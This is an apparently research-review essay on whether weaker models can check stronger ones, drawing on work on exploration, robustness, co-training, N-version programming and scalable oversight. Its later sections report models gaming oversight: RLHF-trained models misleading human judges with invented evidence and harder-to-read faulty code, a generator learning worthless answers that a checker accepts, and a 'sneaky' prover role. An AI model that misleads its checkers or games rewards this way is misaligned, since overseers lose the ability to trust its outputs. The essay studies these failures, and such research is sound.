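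The helper doesn't have to be smaller. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired two 4B models, one much weaker at mathematics than the other. The stronger model wrote 50 tokens, the weaker one added 8, and the stronger one then continued. They tested this without any training, using problems that the stronger model had already failed four times. Within eight attempts, the stronger model solved 18.1% of these problems alone, 23.2% with 8 inserted tokens and 26.6% with 16. Of all these results, this one comes closest to a weaker model finding what a stronger one missed, although the stronger model still wrote nearly all of each solution and an answer key decided which attempts had succeeded. Training with the 8-token insertions gave the stronger model a first-attempt accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary GRPO.

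The explorer doesn't have to be weaker. Punjwani and Goldblum trained explorers from the same starting model as the one they wanted to improve, and gave them a bonus for unusual solutions. Only correct solutions earned the bonus, because otherwise a model could collect it by writing novel nonsense. A separate student then learned from up to 500 of the explorers' best solutions per round. The student beat the strongest standard method, even when that method trained for four times as many steps. When they gave the bonus to the main model instead, its answers became more varied but its general knowledge got worse. This supports keeping the explorer separate, but a developer could still make one from a strong model.

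All four studies test whether exploration helps with training, not with checking. An answer key or a marking program decided which solutions were right, and the helper model did not judge them. The studies are good evidence that a second model can widen a search, but they don't measure how often a weak explorer would accept correct and incorrect solutions if used as a checker.

### Giving a strong model's rules to a weaker one

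To test a rule, a checker has to apply that rule and no other. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025), a survey of how language models propose, apply and validate hypotheses, warns that a model which applies rules unreliably can miss real contradictions, and may then keep a false rule or throw out a true one.

The nearest published design to rule testing is Hypotheses-to-Theories, from Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*. It has four steps:

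1. A model answers training questions whose answers are known, and states each rule it uses. An example in base 16, where A stands for ten and F for fifteen, is 5 + A = F.
2. The system counts how many times each rule appears, which is the rule's *coverage*, and how often the final answer was right when it appeared, which is its *confidence*.
3. It keeps the rules that pass a minimum on both counts.
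4. A model answers new questions with the help of the saved rules.

This process would probably keep the leap-year rule. On a random sample of the years it covers, the rule is right 97% of the time, and the strictest confidence threshold that Zhu and colleagues tried was 90%. A threshold like this makes sense for rules of thumb, which can be useful despite having exceptions. In one of their test sets, on family relationships, a grandmother's daughter may be someone's mother or their aunt. The threshold also allows for occasional mistakes elsewhere in the model's reasoning. But a system that is looking for rare exceptions has to treat one confirmed failure as refuting a rule, however often the rule is right.

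Hypotheses-to-Theories shows that a weaker model can often use a rule that it couldn't have discovered. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4's rules to the older GPT-3.5, which applied them but didn't test them. GPT-3.5 answered 48.4% of the family questions correctly with these rules, compared with 37.6% with rules it had found itself and 21.2% with no rules. It also fully solved 34.4% of the puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, up from 15.2%.

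In arithmetic in bases 16, 11 and 9, however, GPT-4's rules helped GPT-3.5 little when it reasoned step by step. They raised its accuracy only from 20.8% to 23.7%, slightly less than its own rules did. Zhu and colleagues attributed this to GPT-3.5's strong tendency to fall back on prior knowledge, mostly the rules of decimal arithmetic. A checker with this tendency might report that a correct rule for base 11 is wrong, or overlook an error that matches decimal arithmetic. The tendency was partly overcome by a prompting method that broke the problem into parts and looked up the rules separately. With that method, GPT-4's rules raised accuracy from 20.5% to 32.2%.

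### Scoring a solution by how well it teaches

Another way to use a weaker model is to test whether it can learn from the stronger one's solution. In *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a strong model solve each mathematics problem 256 times. They gave each solution to a weaker student model as a worked example, then asked the student to solve three versions of the problem with different numbers, three times each. The solution's score was the share of these nine answers that were correct. For each answer the strong model had given to the original problem, they added up the scores of the solutions that reached it, and they chose the answer with the highest total.

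This can select a correct answer that the strong model seldom gives. Suppose 200 of the 256 solutions reach one answer and 56 reach another. A majority vote would pick the first. But if students score 0.2 on average after reading a solution from the larger group and 0.9 after reading one from the smaller, the totals are 40 and 50.4, so this method picks the second.

On 181 problems, GPT-4o got 87.84% right with a single answer and 91.71% with a majority vote. Teaching scores, with the smaller GPT-4o mini as the student, raised accuracy to 96.69%, nine more problems than the vote. The method needs a lot of computing, since 256 solutions require 2,304 student answers per problem. Ning and colleagues found that with only 24 solutions it still did slightly better than a 256-solution vote.

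The student doesn't seem to need to be weaker. When Llama-3-8B was both teacher and student, accuracy was 82.87%, compared with 64.64% for a majority vote. Using two different students instead of one helped only some of the time. The method does need a set of similar problems with known answers. When Ning and colleagues replaced the altered versions with the closest problems they could find in a training set, the scores helped only where the match was close.

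In this design, the person who sets the exam does the exploring, so the choice of questions matters, as the leap-year rule shows. Suppose the worked example is "1996 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4". A student who follows it will get full marks on 2012, 2023 and 2024. If the exam also includes 1900, which was not a leap year, and the key has the right answer, the student will get that question wrong and expose the fault in the worked example.

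Students also have to follow the method they are shown. On programming problems, Ning and colleagues got better results when teacher and student came from the same family of models, because the student copied the teacher's approach more faithfully. But a student from the same family may also be more likely to share the teacher's blind spots, which would make it less useful as a check.

Wang, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive DualChecker for Mitigating Hallucinations in Distilling Large Language Models*, used a student model's uncertainty, rather than its test results, to choose examples for the teacher's prompts. The teacher, GPT-3.5, labelled Japanese patent texts about green technology, with a confidence score for each label. If the score was low, the system asked again with more detail. A much smaller student model was trained on the labels. The system then added the case the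 student was least sure about in each batch to the teacher's next prompt, with an explanation.

The student's uncertainty did not help on its own. On the task of sorting patents into four environmental categories, the teacher's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed labels, was 67.70 when it was given only similar labelled examples. Adding the cases the student was uncertain about lowered this to 62.69, while the complete system reached 72.52. On the other two tasks, all versions scored within about a point of each other. Uncertainty also won't reveal an error that both models share. If the teacher wrongly labels 1900 as a leap year and the student has learned the same rule, neither model will be uncertain about that label.

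Sakana AI trained a 7B teacher model by giving it both the question and the correct answer, and rewarding explanations that raised the probability a student model assigned to that answer. Students with 32 billion parameters, more than four times the teacher's size, averaged 37.6% on a set of hard tests after learning from these explanations, compared with 34.4% after learning from those of DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. So a good teacher needn't be stronger than its student. But this method assumes that the answer is right. Given the wrong answer "1900 was a leap year", the teacher could earn a good reward by explaining that 1900 is divisible by 4.

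### Letting the strong system search for the rules

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different division of labour, in which the strong system explores possible rules and a weaker judge, such as a person, applies them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary image classifier may learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky, because this rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs.

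Under the proposal, the system searches for written instructions, z, that people could use to label the photographs. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log(how plausible z is to a person) + the sum of log(how probable each known label is to a person who assumes z)

Models trained to imitate human judgements supply both terms, since nobody could rate every candidate by hand. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" fit the labelled photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible. A plausible explanation that doesn't lead people to the right labels scores badly on the second term. People then use the winning explanation to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns from those labels.

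Leap years are a harder case, because the more plausible rule is the false one. Suppose a person who doesn't know about century years considers the short rule ten times as plausible as the full one. Records from 1901 to 2099 fit both rules, so the person still favours the short one. If they then see a record that 1900 had no 29 February, and that record has a 1% chance under the short rule and a 99% chance under the full one, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of the full rule. As with random testing, the method works if the evidence includes an exception. Otherwise it relies on the judge's sense of what is plausible.

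Barnes describes the idea as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching through long texts is difficult, and much of what a model has learned may not be expressible in words a person can use. Writing a guide to dog breeds is feasible, but it is much less clear how to write one for protein folding.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test the full design, in which a strong model states a rule and a weaker, more exploratory model looks for exceptions and decides whether to accept the rule. Existing work covers parts of this design. Small models can add variety in training, weaker models can apply many of a stronger model's rules, and a student model's results can help select better solutions from several candidates. Nearly all the successes depended on known answers.

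A direct test would use a mix of true rules and false ones that fail only in rare cases. It would compare a weak checker that varies its cases, a weak checker that doesn't, and a strong checker told to vary its cases, all on the same budget. The strong checker is an important control because the work on separate explorers suggests that a developer can get exploration without giving up ability. Researchers would run each checker both with and without a reliable record to consult. If the weak explorer did well only with the record, it would be useful as a cheap way to choose what to look up, but its agreement with the generator would be weak evidence that a rule was true. The researchers would also have to report how often each checker rejected a true rule.

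## When agreement between two models is evidence

Most people would trust a generator's answer of 13/18 to the primes problem more if a checker that hadn't seen its work got the same answer. They would probably also trust a rule more after a weaker model had searched for exceptions and found none. The extra trust is reasonable only if the two models were less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a right one.

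### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

The best-known version of the argument comes from ecology. No model of a living population can include everything, so every model contains assumptions that its maker knows are false. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins summarized the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

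Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the example of a pesticide that kills both a prey species and its predators. In the simplest model, the average number of predators per prey animal is

prey growth rate × rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring ÷ predator death rate

The pesticide slows the growth of the prey and raises the death rate of the predators, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. The same thing happens if the model includes a ceiling on prey numbers or a limit on how much each predator can eat. In the simplest model, the two populations also rise and fall in the same cycle forever, but this result disappears when the ceiling is added.

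Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to measurements and experiments, and used simple probability to explain why it works. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of error, the argument has about a 33% chance of containing an error. But if two such arguments are independent, the chance that both contain an error is about 11%. Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume their methods are independent.

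In one of Levins's own examples, two quite different models agree because they share a questionable assumption. Both imply that a species with a high growth rate will have a smaller average population. The assumption is that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it exceeds what its environment can support. Levins points out that nobody intended this when defining the growth rate, and that it may not be true of real species. Adding some extra predation to the simpler model can reverse the result.

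In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement between models is not, in general, evidence about the world. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their argument as three cases. If modellers know that one of the models is true, whatever all the models imply must be true. If all the models are false, their shared conclusion may be false too. If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement proves nothing. Modellers usually look for this kind of agreement, called robustness, when all their models are idealised, and then it doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true. The agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks" (Orzack and Sober, quoted in Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), *Robustness analysis*).

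Levins replied that a model has a core that the modeller believes or wants to test, and other parts included for convenience, so it isn't simply true or false. If a conclusion follows from the core combined with each of the plausible alternatives for the other parts, it follows from the core alone. Finding out whether the core is true takes observation. This reply defends the method but also limits it, because varying the other parts can't reveal a mistake in the core. Adding more models doesn't help if they all have the same core, and Houkes and colleagues conclude that "there is no strength in numbers here per se".

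Two language models also have something like a common core, since they are given the same question and have usually learned from much of the same text. Their agreement is good evidence against a mistake that only one of them would make, but poor evidence against a misconception they both picked up in training. The comparison with ecology is limited, though, because Levins's models were false by design, whereas a language model is more like a measuring instrument that is often right. Agreement between two such instruments can be evidence, and its strength can be calculated.

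### How much an agreement is worth

Let r be the chance that the checker reaches the generator's answer when that answer is right, and s the chance that it reaches the generator's answer when that answer is wrong. If the system accepts an answer whenever the two match, r and s are the true and false acceptance rates of the check. The odds rule then gives

odds after agreement = odds before × (r ÷ s)

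Agreement is therefore evidence that the answer is right only if r is greater than s. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time, so that the odds before the check are 9 to 1, and r is 0.7. The value of the check then depends on s:

| s | How often the two agree | Generator's accuracy when they agree | Generator's accuracy when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 98.4% | 75.0% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
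| 0.7 | 70% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The models agree most often when their agreement provides the least evidence, so a developer who picked the checker with the highest agreement rate would pick the useless one. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out s, which requires a set of questions with known answers, including some that the generator gets wrong.

When the generator gets a question wrong, the checker may get it right or get it wrong in a different way, and either makes s small. The number of possible answers matters a great deal because two wrong answers always match on yes/no questions. If a checker is right 55% of the time on such questions, whether or not the generator is, then r ÷ s is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, and agreement raises the probability that the generator is right from 90% to only about 92%.

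If the answer is a number, even a checker that is right only 30% of the time can provide strong evidence. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers, s is 0.7/100, or 0.007, and r ÷ s is about 43. Agreement would then raise the chance that the generator's answer is right from 90% to 99.7%. This is the best case for a weak checker, because real mistakes tend to cluster. For example, GPT-4o's answer of 25/36 to the primes problem is what anyone would get by forgetting that 2 + 2 is even. If a third of the checker's mistakes were the same as the generator's, r ÷ s would fall from 43 to about 1.3.

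The value of s can even be greater than r, which is a particular danger with weaker checkers. Some questions have a tempting wrong answer that takes skill to avoid. Suppose the generator is still right on 90% of these questions. When it is right, the weaker checker agrees only half the time. When it gives the tempting wrong answer, the checker agrees 80% of the time. Agreement then lowers the chance that the generator is right from 90% to about 85%, and disagreement raises it to about 96%, so a system that accepted only matching answers would keep the less accurate group.

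### What disagreement can reveal without an answer key

Measuring r and s requires known answers. A developer can learn something about accuracy without them under one strong assumption, conditional independence. This means that once the right answer is fixed, one model's mistake doesn't help predict the other's.

The idea comes from co-training, which Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell introduced in 1998 to train two classifiers from a few labelled examples. One of their tasks was to decide whether a web page was the home page of a university course. One classifier used only the words on the page, and the other only the words in links pointing to it. Each classifier's most confident labels on new pages then became training examples. In 2001 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Michael Littman and David McAllester proved that, under conditional independence, the rate at which two such classifiers disagree limits how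 often either can be wrong, with some allowance for the limited number of examples.

The core of the result takes only a little algebra. Take yes/no questions whose right answer is "yes", and let a be the generator's error rate on them and b the checker's. The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b(1 − 2a)

If the generator is wrong no more than half the time, b(1 − 2a) can't be negative, so a can't be larger than the disagreement rate. The same argument works for b, and for questions whose right answer is "no". If both models are wrong 10% of the time, for example, they will disagree on 18% of questions. Someone who saw only the 18% could conclude that neither model was wrong more often than that. (The condition about being wrong no more than half the time is necessary, because two models that always gave the wrong answer would never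 disagree.)

Conditional independence enters in the first step. Multiplying a by (1 − b) assumes that the checker is no more likely to be wrong when the generator is wrong. Without that assumption, all that follows is

disagreement = a + b − 2 × (share of questions that both get wrong)

If the two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, including 8% that both get wrong, they disagree on only 4%. The bound on their error rates would then be 4%, although each model's true error rate is 10%. If their errors overlapped completely, they would never disagree, and the bound would be zero.

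The bound is also less useful when the checker is much weaker. If the generator is wrong 10% of the time, the checker is wrong 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 34% of questions. The resulting upper bound of 34% on the generator's error rate is well above its actual 10%, because most of the disagreements are the checker's own mistakes.

Blum and Mitchell had reason to hope for near-independence because their classifiers looked at different information. Two language models reading the same question lack this advantage. A developer could partly imitate it, for instance by having the generator answer from a company's annual report and the checker from its accounts.

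### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Some engineers also proposed testing programs in pairs on large numbers of inputs and treating matching outputs as correct. This would avoid having to work out the correct outputs, but it assumes that two programs will rarely fail on the same input.

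John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to apply 15 conditions, many of them geometrical, to a set of radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

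Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

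Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings of geometry. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on. But a shared fault didn't always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which isn't equivalent when the computer rounds its numbers. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

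Having programmers work at separate universities gave little protection against shared faults, and neither did experience. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others for everyone. They also suggested that testing might remove the unusual faults first and leave the shared ones. If so, a pair of programs could become more reliable while a growing share of their remaining failures coincided.

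The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers were students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independence implied, not that it was useless.

### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

By the time Knight and Leveson published their results, a mathematical explanation was available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who might write a given program. The difficulty of an input is the share of them whose programs would fail on it. Call this q. If two programmers chosen at random work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is q². Averaged over all inputs,

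chance that both fail = average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only (average of q)². The variance of q measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty, and it is positive unless every input is equally hard. So two programs from the same population will, on average, fail together more often than independence implies, even if their authors work separately.

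Suppose programs fail half the time on the hardest 10% of inputs and 5% of the time on the rest. Then

average failure rate = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 9.5%

chance that both fail = 0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 2.7%

If the two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 0.095², or 0.9%, of inputs. They fail together three times as often as that, and about 92% of their joint failures are on the hard inputs.

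The same agreement can therefore be strong evidence on one question and no evidence on another. If these are yes/no questions, two models that agree on an easy one are right 99.7% of the time. On a hard one, each model does no better than chance, so they are right only half the time when they agree. The average over all agreements is about 97%, which greatly overstates how reliable agreement is on hard questions. Agreement is safer when there are many possible answers, because in some joint failures the two models give different wrong answers. Eckhardt and Lee still count these as joint failures, since the system hasn't produced a right answer.

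The same reasoning applies to sampling one language model twice. The two samples are separate draws, but a question that is hard for the model is hard both times. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but doesn't necessarily change which questions are hard, so it may do little to stop the samples from failing on the same questions.

### Using methods that find different things hard

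In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and

chance that both fail = (average for A × average for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs can then fail together less often than independent ones would. If A and B both have the failure rates in the example above, but none of the 10% of inputs that are hard for A are hard for B, they fail together on 0.7% of inputs, compared with 0.9% under independence.

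In the primes problem, for example, GPT-4o reasoned from a general rule about odd and even numbers, a method that can overlook a special case. A checker that listed all 36 pairs and counted the even sums would be unlikely to overlook 2 + 2, though it might lose count. If the question used the first thousand primes, listing all million pairs would be a bad method for a language model working by hand, while the argument from odd and even numbers would be no harder.

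It therefore matters most whether a checker that explores differently also finds different inputs hard. The invented figures below compare four checkers for the same generator. The generator finds 10% of inputs hard, and it fails on half of those and on 5% of the rest.

| Checker | Failure rate on the generator's hard inputs | Failure rate on other inputs | Overall failure rate | Share of the generator's failures on which the checker also fails |
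|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the generator, with the same hard inputs | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 29% |
| Weaker, with the same hard inputs | 80% | 15% | 21.5% | 49% |
| Weaker, and equally likely to fail on any input | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weaker, but good at the generator's hard inputs | 5% | 20% | 18.5% | 12% |

A checker that fails on 30% of every kind of input does almost as well on the generator's failures as one that is as strong as the generator. The weaker checker that is good at the generator's hard inputs does much better on those failures than either, although it fails about twice as often overall as the strong one. But it raises more false alarms, because it fails on 19% of the inputs that the generator gets right, compared with 7% for the strong checker.

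Littlewood and Miller's result shows that a weaker checker can be the better choice, but not that it usually is. The questions that are hard for the generator may well be even harder for a smaller model trained on similar text. In this example, the smaller model would then miss about half of the generator's failures. Telling it to explore would help only if that changed its method enough to make some of those questions easier.

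### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Coding agents make it easy to write the same program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models, running in five agent systems such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model tried to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

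Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same two conditions, which involve deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle will often contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0) fit inside a circle of radius 1.01, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this fault would report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

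Changing the programming language or the agent system made less difference than one might hope. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems. They conclude that varying the agent, model and language did not amount to using the fundamentally different methods that Littlewood and Miller had in mind.

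Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three from the 48 programs. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But much of the fall in the average is due to one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173.

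Voting removes a fault like that one, which the other two programs don't share, but it can't remove a fault that two of the three share. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none failed more than 419 times, so nearly all of them must have failed close to 419 times. Choosing a better program worked better than voting in this case, since none of the Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any of the million inputs.

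## The view that a stronger model learns to pass a weaker check

The calculations so far have used a fixed false acceptance rate, which a developer could measure once and then rely on. Sceptics of weak checking argue that the rate rises as soon as the developer uses the checker's verdicts to choose between answers or train the generator. They argue that this happens even if the generator isn't trying to cheat, because choosing the answers that a checker accepts favours anything that makes the checker accept them. That includes correctness, but it may also include a confident tone, a tidy layout or a mistake that the checker tends to overlook.

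### How selection favours convincing mistakes

The effect is easiest to calculate for a checker that gives scores. Suppose each score is the solution's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and that both follow a bell curve. The average solution has a quality of 0, and the standard deviation of quality is 1. If the system keeps the solution with the highest score, then

expected quality of the chosen solution = its score ÷ (1 + variance of the errors)

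The table shows the average result for a better checker, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a weaker one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2.

| Checker | Solutions to choose from | Score of the chosen one | Its true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Better | 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Weaker | 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
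| Weaker | 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

In this example, a wider search still finds better solutions, even with the weaker checker. But the overestimate grows as the search widens, and is larger with the weaker checker. The problem is also mild here because very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve. If a few bad solutions get enormous scores, a wide enough search will find them and quality will fall, as seems to have happened in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment.

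Training has a stronger effect because it changes which answers the generator produces. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a developer rewards the generator only for acceptance until every answer passes. If training changes the generator no more than necessary, the rejected answers disappear and the accepted ones keep their relative proportions. The generator's accuracy then rises from 80% to 97% on an easy problem, but only from 2% to about 16% on a hard one, where the other 84% of its answers are wrong but accepted.

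Training has raised accuracy on both problems, but the false acceptance rate has gone from 10% to 100%, even though the checker hasn't changed. Acceptance no longer indicates whether an answer is right, because the generator has already learned all it could from the checker's verdicts. A developer who still trusted the old rates would multiply the odds by 9 again and conclude that 62% of accepted answers to the harder problem were right.

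This assumes that the generator only gives answers it already gave fairly often, but training can also make very rare answers common. Suppose one answer in a million has a flaw that the checker always misses. Someone who checks 1,000 answers has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one, while a training run with 10 million attempts will produce about ten. Under GRPO, such an answer is reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where every attempt without the flaw in its group may have failed. A more capable generator can find more flaws of this kind, and a weaker checker will miss more of them.

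The argument holds only if the checker has weaknesses. Training against a checker with very few, such as Lean's kernel, would mostly teach a generator to produce correct output.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on supervising stronger systems

In August 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about controlling advanced AI, debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, at the ILIAD III conference. Much of the debate was about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a record of the debate on LessWrong. Yudkowsky went first and said he expected "superalignment", or getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions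 or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky had set out his reasons in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. He argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their ratings will learn the errors too. He also argued that people couldn't check an AI's most important outputs, such as a plan to protect the world from other dangerous AI, before acting on them. On this view, checking ordinary outputs more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

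Irving helped to write *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which came from the UK's AI Security Institute. It proposes training models by having them debate each other in front of a weaker judge. Hilton and colleagues argue that this would reward the right behaviour, provided that three other things were in place:

- a guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies;
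- a solution to "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate;
- good human input.

They present this as only a partial solution to the alignment problem. The condition about obfuscated arguments also partly supports the sceptics, since it implies that a judge could otherwise accept a wrong conclusion that nobody in the debate knew how to refute. Irving and Yudkowsky therefore needn't disagree about whether a simple weak check would fail under enough pressure, but they do disagree about whether people, with roughly their current institutions, can find something that wouldn't.

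Paul Christiano seems to take a position between them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for exploited rewards will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, a check could work well for years of ordinary use, or at least for several new models, and its record would still be little evidence of whether it would work on a much more capable one.

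### What training did to human and machine checkers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the sceptics' argument with people as the checkers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems, then compared their verdicts with the known results.

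After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests people thought to try. The models learned to do this without being asked to mislead anyone. This is a worse outcome than in the calculation above, where training on acceptance at least raised accuracy. The people were working under tight time limits, though, and might have done better with more time.

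A machine checker can fail in a similar way even when it is given the correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied checkers that only had to decide whether a generator's final answer to a maths problem matched an answer key. Programs with hand-written rules already do this job, and more than 99% of the answers they accept are correct. But they often fail to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". On average they rejected 14% of correct answers, and more when the generator was stronger.

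Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. The generator had 7 billion parameters and the checker 1.5 billion. Training with the rules alone raised the generator's average score on six sets of maths problems from 41.0% to 55.0%. With the small checker added, it reached 57.3%. So the weak checker improved training, at least for the length of this run.

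After special training for its task, the checker recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%. It was a better checker by the usual measures, but the generator's best score with it was only 55.6%.

After about 450 training steps, the checker's rewards rose sharply. Huang and colleagues had been using GPT-4o to mark answers to a sample of 1,000 training questions at each stage, and those marks showed no similar rise and fell steeply towards the end. The generator had learned to give certain answers that the checker accepted even though they had no mathematical content.

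Huang and colleagues then tried 13 types of worthless answer on a range of checkers. One type fooled the small checker 21.7% of the time before its special training and 35.0% afterwards. The original checker was therefore already easy to fool, although the generator hadn't exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect the generator wasn't strong enough to discover how. If so, a stronger generator might exploit a checker that a weaker one didn't exploit in training, as the sceptics would predict.

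Larger checkers were usually harder to fool, but size alone didn't solve the problem. A 72-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics accepted 12.0% of the worthless answers, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size. Checkers that gave an immediate verdict did much better than most of those that wrote out their reasoning first, and one of them, with only half a billion parameters, accepted almost none of the answers. Huang and colleagues think the text of an answer can steer the reasoning a checker writes after reading it.

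They also used a 3-billion-parameter checker of the immediate kind for a full training run. Throughout the run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the best evidence against the idea that a strong generator will always learn to exploit a weak checker. But the run involved one fairly small generator, and the checker had an answer key. A checker that judges whole solutions without a key can go wrong in many more ways.

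### Retraining the checker on what fooled it

If a generator learns a checker's weaknesses, the developer can retrain the checker on the solutions that got past it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and the school maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues had used. They wanted the generator's solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a weaker reader to check.

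They first showed that training for correctness alone makes solutions less legible. The generator got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were right. Paid reviewers, who had 45 seconds for each solution, became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the generator couldn't reliably solve, which are the ones where checking matters most.

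The alternative is a *prover–verifier game*, an idea that Kirchner and colleagues took from earlier work by Cem Anil and others. A single generator plays two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convincing. Each round has four steps:

1. The checker trains on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, from the original generator and from all earlier rounds. It learns to give the right ones higher scores.
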